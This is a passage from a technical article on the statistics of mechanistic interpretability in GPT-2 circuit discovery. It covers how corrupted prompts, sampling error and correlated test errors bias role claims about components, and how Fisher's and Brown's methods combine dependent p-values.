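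The corruption can also limit how large an effect a metric can measure. After replacement, the right name had an average probability of 0.03, so no head could lower that average by more than 0.03. The threshold for detecting a harmful head was a drop of 0.027, and Negative Name Mover 11.10 fell short with a drop of 0.022. With noise, the probability started at 0.13 and both Negative Name Movers reached the threshold.

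All six combinations detected head 8.6, but this agreement depended on which name Zhang and Nanda had corrupted. In a second experiment, they left the last "John" alone and corrupted the first two names instead, either with noise or by substituting random names. None of the six combinations then detected any S-Inhibition head, including 8.6. Five of them found all three Name Movers, including two that no combination had detected with the original corruption.

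So the six combinations agreed within each experiment, but the answer about head 8.6 changed between the two, probably because the second corruption removes "Mary" from the sentence. Restoring head 8.6 can help the Name Movers choose between names, but they can't copy the right name if it's missing. Changing the metric, or replacing names instead of adding noise, doesn't put "Mary" back in the sentence.

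The comparison also weakened a prominent claim about factual recall. Using noise, Meng and colleagues had found that a model's early and middle MLP layers matter most for prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment in GPT-2 XL on 145 pairs of prompts, restoring several neighbouring MLP layers at a time. Noise again produced a clear peak around layer 16, but the peak was hardly visible with replacement. Across different numbers of restored layers, the noise peak was two to five times as high as the replacement peak.

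They don't conclude that the noise result was an illusion. On addition and subtraction in another model, GPT-J, replacement gave a peak up to four times sharper than noise did. It is therefore hard to predict which method will give the sharper peak, so researchers can't correct noise-based results simply by scaling them down.

### Sampling error and systematic error

All the errors above are systematic, meaning they come from the kind of prompt the researcher chose. Tests that use the same collection of prompts can also share a sampling error. If a component happens to matter unusually much on those prompts, every test run on them will tend to overrate it. A new collection of the same kind of prompt would produce a different sampling error but the same systematic error.

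Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat circuit discovery as the estimation of an average. If $S(e,x,x_{\text{corr}})$ is the effect of component $e$ on one pair of prompts, the quantity a researcher is trying to estimate is

$$\mu_e=\mathbb{E}_{(x,x_{\text{corr}})\sim\mathcal D}\big[S(e,x,x_{\text{corr}})\big],$$

where $\mathcal D$ is the distribution from which the pairs come. The corrupted prompt is part of this definition. With unlimited data a researcher would learn $\mu_e$ exactly, but only for that kind of corruption.

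For each prompt, Méloux and colleagues computed the exact effect of every connection in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation of these effects was often about half the mean. When they approximated the effects with attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the approximation adds noise to effects that already vary.

If an effect's standard deviation across prompts is half its mean and the prompts are independent, the average over $n$ prompts has a relative standard error of $0.5/\sqrt n$, which is 5% with 100 prompts and 0.5% with 10,000. In the constructed example, component $P$ had a measured effect of 2. If that effect has a standard deviation of 1 across prompts, 100 prompts would give $2\pm0.1$ and 10,000 would give $2\pm0.01$. A well-matched corruption would give 0, so adding prompts makes the researcher more confident in a wrong estimate without bringing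 it closer to 0.

Varying the order of the first two names would help, whether or not the number of prompts increased. All the clean prompts in the example follow the pattern "John, Mary, John". If half of them followed the pattern "Mary, John, John", exchanging the names would shift $P$ in the opposite direction in that half. Noising $P$ would then lower the logit difference by 2 in one half and raise it by 2 in the other, for an average of zero.

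Resampling checks have the same limitation. Méloux and colleagues used the bootstrap (random sampling with replacement) to draw 100 new data sets from each original, then searched for a circuit with each one. They compared the circuits by their Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average over three models and three tasks was 0.561, which means that two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72.

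The index was higher when Méloux and colleagues generated new data sets (0.790) or paraphrased the prompts (0.799). They infer that the general mechanism is more stable under changes of wording than under sampling noise. They may be right, but a bootstrap sample omits about a third of the original prompts and repeats others, so it contains less information than a new data set of the same size. The paraphrase figure also excludes one of the three tasks.

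They tentatively propose that researchers call a circuit stable if its bootstrap index exceeds 0.8. This would catch circuits that depend on a few unusual prompts, but it wouldn't catch component $P$, because every bootstrap sample would contain the same exchanged names. Researchers have to change the corruption itself to examine that kind of dependence. When Méloux and colleagues varied the strength of Gaussian noise from 0.01 to 5 in GPT-2 small, the important components changed, and the overlap between circuits varied most at a strength of about 0.2.

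A formal guarantee against sampling error is also possible. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, delete prompts at random many times, run a circuit search on what remains, and keep only the components on which the searches agree. If $p_{\text{del}}$ is the probability of deleting each prompt and $\tau$ the share of agreement required, their theorem guarantees with high confidence that the decision about a component stays the same after any

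$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}}\right\rfloor$$

insertions, deletions or substitutions of prompts. With both values at 0.9, $r$ is 4.

In the image experiments, the method removed some misleading components, such as a bird neuron from a circuit for crocodiles, and the resulting circuits worked better on unfamiliar kinds of images. This can work when a misleading feature affects only some of the examples, because the searches' results then differ where that feature matters. If every corrupted prompt has the same flaw, the searches will all return the same wrong result. Correcting the flaw would mean replacing every prompt, which is far more substitutions than the guarantee covers.

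### Templates and individual prompts

Most IOI prompts come from templates, fixed sentences into which a program inserts names, places and objects. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) separates variation due to drawing new prompts from variation due to changing the template.

To measure resampling variance, they drew four subsets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the circuits found in each. They could reduce this variance with a better approximation. The usual method moves the input in small steps from the corrupted prompt to the clean one and weights the gradient at each step equally. Their method weights each gradient by how far the activation moved in that step. Its circuits overlapped at least as much as those from the usual method, and often more.

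A better approximation doesn't remove the variation between templates. Wu and colleagues took 1,000 prompts for subject–verb agreement, the task of choosing a singular or plural verb, and found a circuit in GPT-2 small for each one separately. The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between them. In one case, a patch based on one prompt's circuit was meant to encourage plural verbs but encouraged singular verbs on another prompt.

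This seems to conflict with the index of 0.799 that Méloux and colleagues obtained after paraphrasing. The results probably differ because Wu and colleagues compared circuits for individual prompts, while Méloux and colleagues averaged scores over whole data sets. Such averages can be stable even if they combine several different circuits.

If a role claim covers only one sentence pattern, a circuit specific to that pattern is the right answer. If the claim covers the task in general, testing on one template introduces an error that resembles systematic error, because adding names and places can't remove it, but also resembles sampling error, because adding templates can reduce it.

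A varied set of templates can still use only one kind of corruption. The IOI data of Wu and colleagues has 14 templates, covering both orders of the first two names. Every corrupted prompt replaces the repeated name with a third name and keeps the first two. A component that responds only to the first two names would have the same activation on the clean and corrupted prompts in all 14 templates, so the patching tests would miss it.

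Circuit scores also varied greatly between prompts. Wu and colleagues measure *unfaithfulness*, which is zero if the circuit reproduces the full model's change in output between the corrupted and the clean prompt. Most prompts from one agreement template scored low, but one reached 20. For that prompt, a circuit of 31 connections scored 0.267, and adding more connections raised the score to around 80. They consider this variation largely benign because it arises from dividing by the full model's change in output when that change is close to zero. However, other tests that divide by the same small change would also give extreme values for those prompts, and a researcher could mistake this for agreement about the component.

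### Prompts outside the tested distribution

The clean prompts can also hide a component's role. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. In the training data, checking for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets gave the same answer as checking for proper nesting. Strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers but aren't properly nested, showed which rule a model had learned.

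Li and colleagues then ablated the attention patterns by making every head attend equally to all earlier tokens. Accuracy fell by an average of only 0.6% on strings like those in training, but the effects on unfamiliar strings were substantial. Models with heads that detect violations of nesting became worse at applying the nesting rule, while models with another type of head that also tracks nesting improved. Across models, the effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings correlated at only 0.24.

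That correlation may be low partly because accuracy changed so little on the familiar strings. The models are also tiny. The main experiment ablated all heads at once, but ablating single heads or using mean ablation gave the same pattern for the two types of head. Li and colleagues suggest that backup circuits compensate for the ablation on familiar data but become unreliable on unfamiliar data. They conclude that an ablation with no effect is weak evidence against a proposed mechanism.

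## How is the correlation between the tests' errors measured?

Two tests that share a baseline or a set of corrupted prompts also share part of their error, and the rest is specific to each test. How strongly their agreement supports a finding depends on the size of the shared part.

### A model of the error

A simple model writes the score that test $t$ gives to component $c$ as a sum:

$$s_{t,c}=\theta_c+b_c+p_c+e_{t,c}.$$

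$\theta_c$ is the component's true effect, and $b_c$ is the baseline error, for example the harm from spoofing. The prompt-set error $p_c$ comes from accidental features of the corrupted prompts, such as the reversed name order that made component $P$ look important. For attribution patching, the test's own error $e_{t,c}$ includes the error of the gradient approximation. The model assumes that the three errors are independent of one another and of the true effect. Their variances across components are $\sigma_b^2$, $\sigma_p^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$.

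Two tests with the same baseline and the same corrupted prompts share $b_c$ and $p_c$. The covariance of their errors is therefore $\sigma_b^2+\sigma_p^2$, and dividing it by the variance of each test's error gives the *error correlation*:

$$r=\frac{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_p^2+\sigma_e^2}.$$

So $r$ is the fraction of the error variance that the two tests share. If the baseline contributes a variance of 5, the corrupted prompts 3, and unshared sources 2, then $r=0.8$. Two tests that shared only the baseline would have $r=0.5$, and two that shared only the corrupted prompts would have $r=0.3$.

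Real tests fit the model less closely because the baseline error $b_c$ can have a different weight in each test, and $r$ depends on those weights. Path patching sends the replacement value along fewer routes, so it may pick up only part of $b_c$. Attribution patching can exaggerate $b_c$, as in the toy network, where its estimate was two and a half times the true drop.

A correlation is also unaffected by any error that is the same for every component. If a baseline adds 0.1 to every head's measured effect, all the tests are wrong by 0.1 but $r$ doesn't change. This matters for spoofing, because Li and Janson's excess loss is never negative and so doesn't average out to zero. A researcher who reports $r$ should report the average error too.

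### How many independent tests the results are worth

The error correlation determines how much a researcher gains by averaging several tests. Suppose there are $k$ tests whose errors have the same variance $\sigma^2$, and every pair has the same correlation $r$. The variance of the average error contains $k$ variances and $k(k-1)$ covariances:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar\varepsilon)=\frac{k\sigma^2+k(k-1)r\sigma^2}{k^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\big[1+(k-1)r\big].$$

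The average of $m$ independent tests would have a variance of $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal and solving for $m$ gives the *effective number of tests*:

$$k_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

Four tests at $r=0.8$ are worth $4/3.4$, or about 1.2 independent tests.

| Number of tests | $r=0$ | $r=0.3$ | $r=0.5$ | $r=0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.54 | 1.33 | 1.11 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.11 | 1.60 | 1.18 |
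| 10 | 10 | 2.70 | 1.82 | 1.22 |
| Upper limit | none | 3.33 | 2 | 1.25 |

As $k$ grows, the effective number approaches $1/r$. A researcher whose tests all have errors correlated at 0.8 can never reach the equivalent of two independent tests, however many more of the same kind they run. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), which uses the same variance formula for human ratings of chatbots, turns it round to find the number of observations needed for a given effective number $k_0$:

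$$k=\frac{k_0(1-r)}{1-k_0r}.$$

At $r=0.3$, it takes 4 tests to be worth at least 2 independent ones, but 21 tests to be worth 3.

If the correlations differ from pair to pair, their average can replace $r$, and the formula for the variance of a plain average stays exact as long as the tests have equal variances. Clemen and Winkler (1985) similarly concluded in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that sources with jointly distributed errors are together worth a smaller number of independent sources. The effective number describes only how precise an average is. It doesn't account for an error that all the tests share on every component, and it doesn't by itself give the probability that a role claim is true.

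### Shared clean runs and denominators

Some correlation arises when several tests subtract their results from the same clean run, even if their baselines and corrupted prompts differ. Any chance error in that run shifts all their results. The same problem occurs in experiments that compare several treatments with one control group. Dunnett (1955), in *A Multiple Comparison Procedure for Comparing Several Treatments with a Control*, pointed out that an earlier method wrongly treated such comparisons as independent, although they all include the same control.

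One of his examples compares the breaking strength of fabric after three chemical processes with that of a standard fabric. The standard averaged 50 pounds over three samples, and the processes averaged 61, 52 and 45. If the three standard samples happened to be 5 pounds weaker than usual, all three differences would be 5 pounds too high.

Let $X_0$ be the control's average over $n_0$ observations, and $X_i$ the average of treatment $i$ over $n_i$ observations, all independent and with variance $\sigma^2$. The differences $X_i-X_0$ and $X_j-X_0$ have only $X_0$ in common, so their covariance is $\sigma^2/n_0$. Their correlation is

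$$\rho_{ij}=\frac{1/n_0}{\sqrt{(1/n_i+1/n_0)(1/n_j+1/n_0)}}.$$

The correlation is 0.5 when all groups are the same size, and it falls to 0.2 when the control has four times as many observations as each treatment.

Now take three tests of one head, using zero, mean and resample ablation, on the same IOI prompts. Each measures the drop from the clean logit difference. The situation differs from Dunnett's because the ablated runs use the same prompts as the clean run, so the logit differences tend to be high or low together. Let $c$ be the correlation across prompts between the clean logit difference and an ablated one, and $a$ the correlation between two ablated ones. If all of them have the same variance, the correlation between two measured drops is

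$$\frac{1-2c+a}{2(1-c)}.$$

When $a=c$, the correlation between the drops is again 0.5. But two ablated runs lack the same head, so they may well resemble each other more than either resembles the clean run. With $c=0.5$ and $a=0.8$, the correlation is 0.8.

This correlation is between the tests' sampling errors. Adding prompts shrinks these errors but doesn't change the correlation between them. With thousands of prompts, the sampling errors are likely to be small compared with the baseline error. Their correlation is also easy to overlook, because an unusual clean run shifts every head's score by the same amount, which doesn't affect a correlation across heads. A researcher has to repeat the tests on new sets of prompts to see it.

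A shared denominator has a similar effect on relative errors. Suppose the true denominator is 4 but the researcher measures 3.6. Two tests with drops of 1 and 2 then score 0.28 and 0.56, when they should score 0.25 and 0.50. Both scores are 11% too high. Since the logarithm of a ratio is a difference,

$$\log\frac{N_i}{D}=\log N_i-\log D,$$

Dunnett's argument also applies to scores that are ratios with a shared denominator. If the numerators and the denominator have independent relative errors of equal variance, the errors of two such scores have a correlation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale. An error in the denominator can't change the ranking of the heads within a test, but it can push a head over a fixed threshold in all the tests at once.

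### Correlated scores and correlated errors

It is tempting to estimate $r$ by running two tests on every head and correlating their scores. The trouble is that two accurate tests will also give similar scores, because they both respond to the same true effects. In the error model, the correlation between two tests' scores is

$$\text{corr}(s_1,s_2)=\frac{\sigma_\theta^2+\sigma_b^2+\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_\theta^2+\sigma_b^2+\sigma_p^2+\sigma_e^2},$$

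where $\sigma_\theta^2$ is the variance of the true effects. Two invented cases show how little this says about $r$:

| Variance of true effects | Variance of shared errors | Variance of each test's own error | Score correlation | Error correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0 | 10 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Four tests provide as much evidence as four independent tests in the first case and as 1.2 in the second, and a researcher can't tell the two cases apart from the scores alone. Li and Janson's rank correlations between ablation methods are correlations of scores, so they can't show how dependent the methods' errors are.

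The same difficulty affects standard checks of agreement. *F03 — Convergent Validity*, a page on Mechanistic Validity, a website about evaluating interpretability claims, recommends rank correlations between different methods' importance scores and treats a value above 0.8 as strong agreement. It treats agreement as evidence that the methods have found something real, but says that a shared bias could also explain it.

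To identify the tests' errors, a researcher needs components whose roles are already known. The researcher runs each test on every component and records a 1 if the result is wrong and a 0 if it is right. The correlation between two tests' lists of ones and zeros estimates the correlation between their errors.

The researcher should compute the correlation between the tests' errors separately for components where the role claim is true and components where it is false. For example, if two tests make no errors on 100 true claims and each independently accepts half of 100 false claims, their errors are uncorrelated within each group. Over all 200 claims, however, the correlation is 0.33, because all the errors are on the false claims.

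No published study appears to have measured error correlation in this way for causal tests on model components. Researchers have measured it for language models that judge text, where people supply the right answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the majority view of 100 human annotators. The average error correlation was 0.391, which makes the nine judges worth 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When the nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Kohli calculates 99.99% for independent judges.

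Some of this correlation could come from difficult items that any judge would get wrong. To test this, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items on which the annotators had disagreed to a similar degree. The average correlation after shuffling was only 0.060, so difficulty as measured by annotator disagreement explains little of the 0.391. Items that are easy for people but hard for language models would still contribute to it. Errors caused by shared difficulty reduce the effective number as much as other correlated errors do, so the cause hardly matters to someone who wants to combine the verdicts.

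In a second study, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges had an average error correlation of 0.206 and together gave as much evidence as 3.51 independent judges. Choosing judges from different model families, or with different prompts or training seeds, didn't eliminate the shared errors. The procedure also applies to causal tests, with components in place of sentence pairs, but neither study's figures do.

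### Where to find components with known roles

One option is to build a model around a known circuit. Tracr, a compiler DeepMind released in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so its user knows what every component does. The user can then measure false positives on components the program doesn't need and false negatives on components it does need.

Compiled models may be too clean, however. They have no backup heads unless the programmer writes them in. Components that the program doesn't need contribute nothing, so ablating them with zeros can't do any harm. Several of the artefacts that tests share in GPT-2 couldn't occur, so a low error correlation in a compiled model wouldn't show that the tests are independent in a trained one.

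InterpBench (2024), a collection of small transformers trained to carry out known circuits, including a simplified one for IOI, is meant to be more realistic. During training, the algorithm swaps activations between inputs and penalises the model if a component outside the intended circuit affects the output. This makes the labels more trustworthy but also favours resample ablation, because resampling a component outside the circuit should then do almost nothing. Zero-ablating one could still change the output. InterpBench may therefore be suitable for studying errors from zero ablation, while underestimating the false positives that resample ablation produces in ordinary models.

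Another option is to randomise a network so that it contains no learned mechanism at all. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends this as a general check. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people, and the standard analysis found brain regions that responded to emotion. The paper's proposal is to run the full interpretability method on the trained network and on $B$ randomised copies. If $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the score on the trained network and $T^{(b)}$ the score on copy $b$, the p-value is

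$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b:\,T^{(b)}\ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}.$$

Its smallest possible value is about 0.048 with 20 copies and 0.0099 with 100.

The paper tries this on *probes*, simple models trained to predict a property of the text from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews far better than guessing, but none did statistically significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the randomised copies.

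These experiments involve no ablation, but a researcher could run several causal tests on the same randomised networks and count how often they support the same false claim. Such a count has three limitations. It covers only false positives, because no claim about a learned mechanism is true in a randomised network. The network also can't do the task, so the denominators of the usual scores would be close to zero. And some of the harm from a bad baseline depends on how trained layers respond to strange activations, but a fully randomised network has no trained layers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests randomising only one block of layers. That would leave the later layers trained, although they would receive strange activations even before any ablation.

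A randomised component can also carry information. In the part-of-speech experiment, much of the information was already in the vectors for the individual words and survived a pass through random layers. Similarly, a randomised head has not learned to track the repeated name, but its activation may still contain some trace of that name. The randomised network therefore counts as a known negative only if the role claim is about the learned mechanism.

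The remaining option is to use heads in the trained model that have no plausible role in the task. This keeps the real later layers, with their backups and their responses to odd inputs, but it is hard to know that a head has no role. Labelling every head outside the published IOI circuit as irrelevant would be circular, because Wang and colleagues traced that circuit with ABC prompts, and tests using the same prompts would share errors with the labels. Mechanistic Validity similarly warns that a method's agreement with a reference circuit is partly automatic when the circuit comes from the same family of methods.

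Some claims about GPT-2's heads can be shown false from word order alone, because the heads can't attend to later tokens. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", nothing the model computes at "Mary" can depend on the second "John". If the prompts are balanced so that the first two names don't reveal which one will return, no head at that position carries information about which name is repeated. Yet replacing a head's activation there with its value from an ABC prompt could damage the model's representation of "Mary", which the Name Movers later use. The logit difference would then drop in both noising and path patching, and both tests would support the false claim that the head carries this information.

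Early positions like this one provide known negatives inside the model under study, but no known positives. The tests' errors there may also differ from their errors at the end of the sentence, where the S-Inhibition heads act. If each test is wrong on 5% of components, 100 known negatives would produce only about five errors per test, which would leave the estimated correlation very uncertain. Adding many related positions from the same model would help less than their number suggests, because neighbouring activations are similar.

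### Comparing tests across unrelated tasks

Psychologists have a way to detect shared error when they don't know the true values. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed measuring several traits with each of several methods and correlating all the results. Two methods should agree when they measure the same trait. If one method gives similar results for traits that should be different, the similarity probably comes from the method.

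They illustrate this with a 1934 study of schoolchildren, in which ratings by classmates and a word-association test both measured courtesy and honesty, among other traits. The classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with the word-association score for courtesy. The ratings seem to have reflected how much classmates liked a child in general, or something else about the rating method, far more than courtesy itself.

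For causal tests, tasks take the place of traits. Mechanistic Validity suggests comparing IOI with Greater-Than, in which the model completes an event's end year with a year later than its start. The matrix below shows invented correlations, across GPT-2's 144 heads, between the scores from two tests on these two tasks. Half the variance in each score comes from the head's true effect on the task, 30% from error that the test repeats on both tasks, and 20% from error specific to that test on that task.

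| | Zero ablation, IOI | Zero ablation, Greater-Than | Noising, IOI | Noising, Greater-Than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation, IOI | 1 | | | |
| Zero ablation, Greater-Than | 0.3 | 1 | | |
| Noising, IOI | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | |
| Noising, Greater-Than | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 |

Scores from the two tests correlate at 0.5 on the same task, and scores from the same test correlate at 0.3 across tasks. Since the tasks are assumed to use unrelated heads, the 0.3 must be method error. If the two figures were reversed, the scores would depend more on the test than on the task.

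Real tasks may share some heads, such as early heads that help with almost any text. Those heads would raise all the correlations between IOI and Greater-Than, including the zeros in the table. Campbell and Fiske's remedy is to compare two correlations. In their invented matrix, two traits correlate at 0.51 when measured by the same method and at 0.22 when measured by different methods. They attribute the difference to the method.

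This comparison works best when the methods are independent. If the second test in the example were path patching with zeros, both tests would overrate heads whose average activation is far from zero, on both IOI and Greater-Than. The zeros in the table would rise, and so would the agreement on the same task. A researcher might then attribute the shared error to general-purpose heads. Campbell and Fiske recognised that overlapping methods raise all the correlations between them, and thought evidence of relative validity might be the most a researcher could hope for.

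The matrix also cannot distinguish errors caused by corrupted prompts from true effects. Each task has its own set of corrupted prompts, so an error from the ABC prompts affects the IOI scores but not the Greater-Than scores. Noising and path patching would then agree with each other on IOI, while each method's IOI scores would differ from its Greater-Than scores. A true effect would produce the same pattern. The matrix can reveal the part of the baseline error $b_c$ that recurs across tasks, but not the prompt-set error $p_c$. Using two corrupted sets for each task, and treating each set as a separate method, would expose some of the prompt-set error.

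Psychologists have since fitted statistical models that try to divide the variance between traits and methods. According to *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, which extends the original framework, these models often fail to converge, and researchers disagree about which one to use. With only two tasks and a few tests, inspecting the matrix directly is probably safer.

### A large comparison of circuits

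Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, searched for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small with every combination of a set of published choices, including the search objective, the ablation method, the corrupted prompts and the metric. He registered the analysis plan before running the main experiment. The plan contained 18,480 combinations, but one of the seven search objectives crashed every time, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of those, no circuit met the required score. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit and a claim about it.

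The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of the connections that appeared in either one. The average overlap was 14%, about 45 times what chance would give for circuits of the median size (200 of 32,491 connections). Méloux and colleagues got an average overlap of 56% when they resampled only the prompts, but they used different search settings and averaged over several models and tasks.

A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a short claim about which layers it mainly used and how many components it involved. The claims differed in 73.2% of pairs. The most common claim (41.1% of the total) placed the behaviour in early layers, and the second most common (28.5%) placed it in late layers.

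Much of this disagreement reflects the size of the circuits, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. When Mahale removed size from the claims and compared only circuits of equal size, the layers still differed in 27.1% of pairs, compared with 38.2% for random circuits of the same sizes. The searches therefore did find something, but less consistently than one would want from methods meant to locate the same mechanism.

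Mahale also estimated which choices most affected circuit size. He attributed 78.8% of the variance in the logarithm of circuit size to the interaction between ablation method and corruption, and 4.4% to the ablation method alone. An interaction means that the effect of changing the ablation method depends on which corrupted prompts are used. The 78.8% may include some effect of the corrupted prompts on their own, because his breakdown gives no separate share for corruption and he varied the corruption only for the ablation methods that need corrupted prompts.

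The 78.8% figure measures variation in circuit size, and nobody knows the correct size of the IOI circuit, so the figure is neither an error correlation nor the fraction of error that tests share. Two settings can produce circuits of different sizes without either being wrong if they are used to study different questions, and agreement can come from a shared artefact. The choices that determined size also had little influence on the claims. Using a single ablation method would reduce the proportion of differing pairs only from 73.2% to 70.1%, and using a single corruption would reduce it to 70.9%, compared with 59.4% for a single metric.

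The result casts some doubt on the assumption that baseline error and prompt-set error are additive. If the two interact as strongly as the choices that determine circuit size, researchers can't work out the error correlation for tests that share both a baseline and a prompt set from tests that share only one, and would have to measure each combination separately. The evidence so far is a single-author preprint about one model and one task. Mahale has registered a plan to repeat the study on a second model, Pythia-160M, but had not run it when he published the preprint in August 2026.

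## What happens when Fisher's method combines dependent tests?

Fisher's method, the best-known formal rule for merging the results of separate tests, combines their p-values into a single p-value. It is exact when the tests are independent but exaggerates the evidence when they are positively correlated. Later methods correct for this to varying degrees. Much of the work on these corrections comes from genetics and clinical trials, but the same arithmetic applies to tests on an attention head.

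### P-values for causal tests

Every p-value belongs to a *null hypothesis*, a precise statement that the researcher hopes to reject. Suppose a researcher noises head 8.6 on $n$ prompts and records the drop in logit difference on each. A natural null hypothesis is that the average drop over all prompts of this kind is zero. If the sample has an average drop $\bar D$ and a standard deviation $s$, the test statistic is

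$$z=\frac{\bar D}{s/\sqrt n}.$$

If the null hypothesis is true and the sample is large, $z$ follows a standard normal distribution. The *p-value* is the probability, under the null hypothesis, that $z$ is at least as large as the value observed, $p=1-\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. With 100 prompts and a standard deviation of 1, an average drop of 0.1645 gives $z=1.645$ and $p=0.05$. This p-value is one-sided because the role claim predicts a drop rather than a change in either direction.

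If the null hypothesis is true, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Fisher's method relies on this property.

### Fisher's statistic

For $k$ tests with p-values $p_1,\dots,p_k$, Fisher's statistic is

$$T=-2\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log p_i.$$

Under the null hypothesis, a single term exceeds $t$ with probability

$$P(-2\log p>t)=P(p<e^{-t/2})=e^{-t/2},$$

which makes it a chi-squared variable with 2 degrees of freedom, a mean of 2 and a variance of 4. The sum of $k$ independent terms of this kind has a chi-squared distribution with $2k$ degrees of freedom. This last step is the only one that needs independence. The mean of $T$ is $2k$ whether or not the tests are independent, but its variance is $4k$ only if the terms are uncorrelated.

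If four tests of head 8.6 each give $p=0.05$, then $T=4\times5.99=23.97$. With 8 degrees of freedom, the combined p-value is

$$e^{-T/2}\sum_{j=0}^{3}\frac{(T/2)^j}{j!}=0.0023.$$

If the four tests are one test repeated, all four p-values are always equal, and $T$ reaches 23.97 exactly when that p-value is 0.05 or less. The correct combined p-value is therefore 0.05, more than 20 times what Fisher's method gives.

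The exaggeration grows as the threshold gets stricter. With four copies of one test, Fisher's p-value falls below 0.05 14.4% of the time when the null hypothesis is true. At a threshold of 0.01 the rate is 8.1%, and at 0.001 it is 3.8%, or 38 times the intended rate.

Even with independent tests, a small combined p-value is evidence only that at least one of the individual null hypotheses is false. Fisher's method tests the *global null hypothesis*, which Gui, Jiang and Wang (2023) define in *Aggregating Dependent Signals with Heavy-Tailed Combination Tests* as the statement that every individual null hypothesis is true. In the toy network, where only zero ablation destroys the output, Fisher's method would reject the global null hypothesis because of that one result, even though the role claim is false.

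### Brown's correction

Brown proposed a correction for dependence in 1975. It keeps Fisher's statistic but compares it with a different distribution. The variance of $T$ now includes a covariance for every pair of tests:

$$\operatorname{Var}(T)=4k+2\sum_{i<j}\operatorname{Cov}(-2\log p_i,\,-2\log p_j).$$

For one-sided p-values from normal test statistics with correlation $\rho$, Kost and McDermott (2002) approximated the covariance as

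$$C(\rho)=3.263\rho+0.710\rho^2+0.027\rho^3.$$

They fitted this formula to numerical results. In *Accurate p-Value Calculation for Generalized Fisher's Combination Tests Under Dependence*, Zhang and Wu (2020) later derived an exact series whose first three coefficients agree with the formula's to three decimal places.

Brown's method then treats $T$ as a chi-squared variable with $f$ degrees of freedom multiplied by a constant $c$, choosing both to match the mean and variance of $T$:

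$$c=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(T)}{4k},\qquad f=\frac{8k^2}{\operatorname{Var}(T)}.$$

For four tests with $\rho=0.8$, the covariance is 3.08 per pair. There are six pairs, so the variance rises from 16 to 52.9, which gives $c=3.31$ and $f=2.42$. Dividing 23.97 by 3.31 gives 7.24, which a chi-squared variable with 2.42 degrees of freedom exceeds with probability 0.040. Combining four tests that each have a p-value of 0.05 therefore lowers the p-value only to 0.04. Each independent test contributes two degrees of freedom, so 2.42 corresponds to 1.21 independent tests, close to the effective number of 1.18 for four tests whose errors have a correlation of 0.8.

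A researcher can estimate $\rho$ without knowing what the head does. If two tests use the same prompts, the correlation between their average drops equals the correlation between their drops on individual prompts, and the researcher has already recorded those drops. A value of 0.8 is plausible for tests that share a clean run, as in the earlier example, where the two ablated runs resemble each other more than either resembles the clean run.

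*A Two-Step Test to Identify Zero-Inflated Biomarkers in Early-Phase Clinical Trials* (Xi and Wang, 2025) simulates how often Fisher's and Brown's methods reject a true null hypothesis. The simulation used a threshold of 0.05 and drew 10,000 pairs of p-values from correlated normal variables at each correlation from 0 to 0.8. Fisher's false positive rate rose above 7% once the correlation passed 0.4 and reached almost 9% at 0.8. Brown's stayed within one percentage point of 5%.

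Brown's correction also fails at stricter thresholds. Zhang and Wu simulated 10 to 50 tests with many correlation patterns. Brown's correction was accurate at 0.05 but produced clearly too many false positives at 0.001. At $2.5\times10^{-6}$, the false positive rate was more than 10 times the intended rate in over a quarter of their settings, and as high as 200 times in some. Geneticists use this threshold because they test about 20,000 genes, and $0.05/20{,}000=2.5\times10^{-6}$. Circuit searches can need equally strict thresholds. The same division gives 0.00035 for GPT-2 small's 144 heads and $1.5\times10^{-6}$ for the 32,491 connections in Mahale's comparison of IOI circuits.

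The failure occurs because Brown's method matches the mean and variance of $T$ but not its extreme tail. For normal test statistics with a common positive correlation, very large values of $T$ become rarer at roughly the rate

$$e^{-T/(2[1+(k-1)\rho])}.$$

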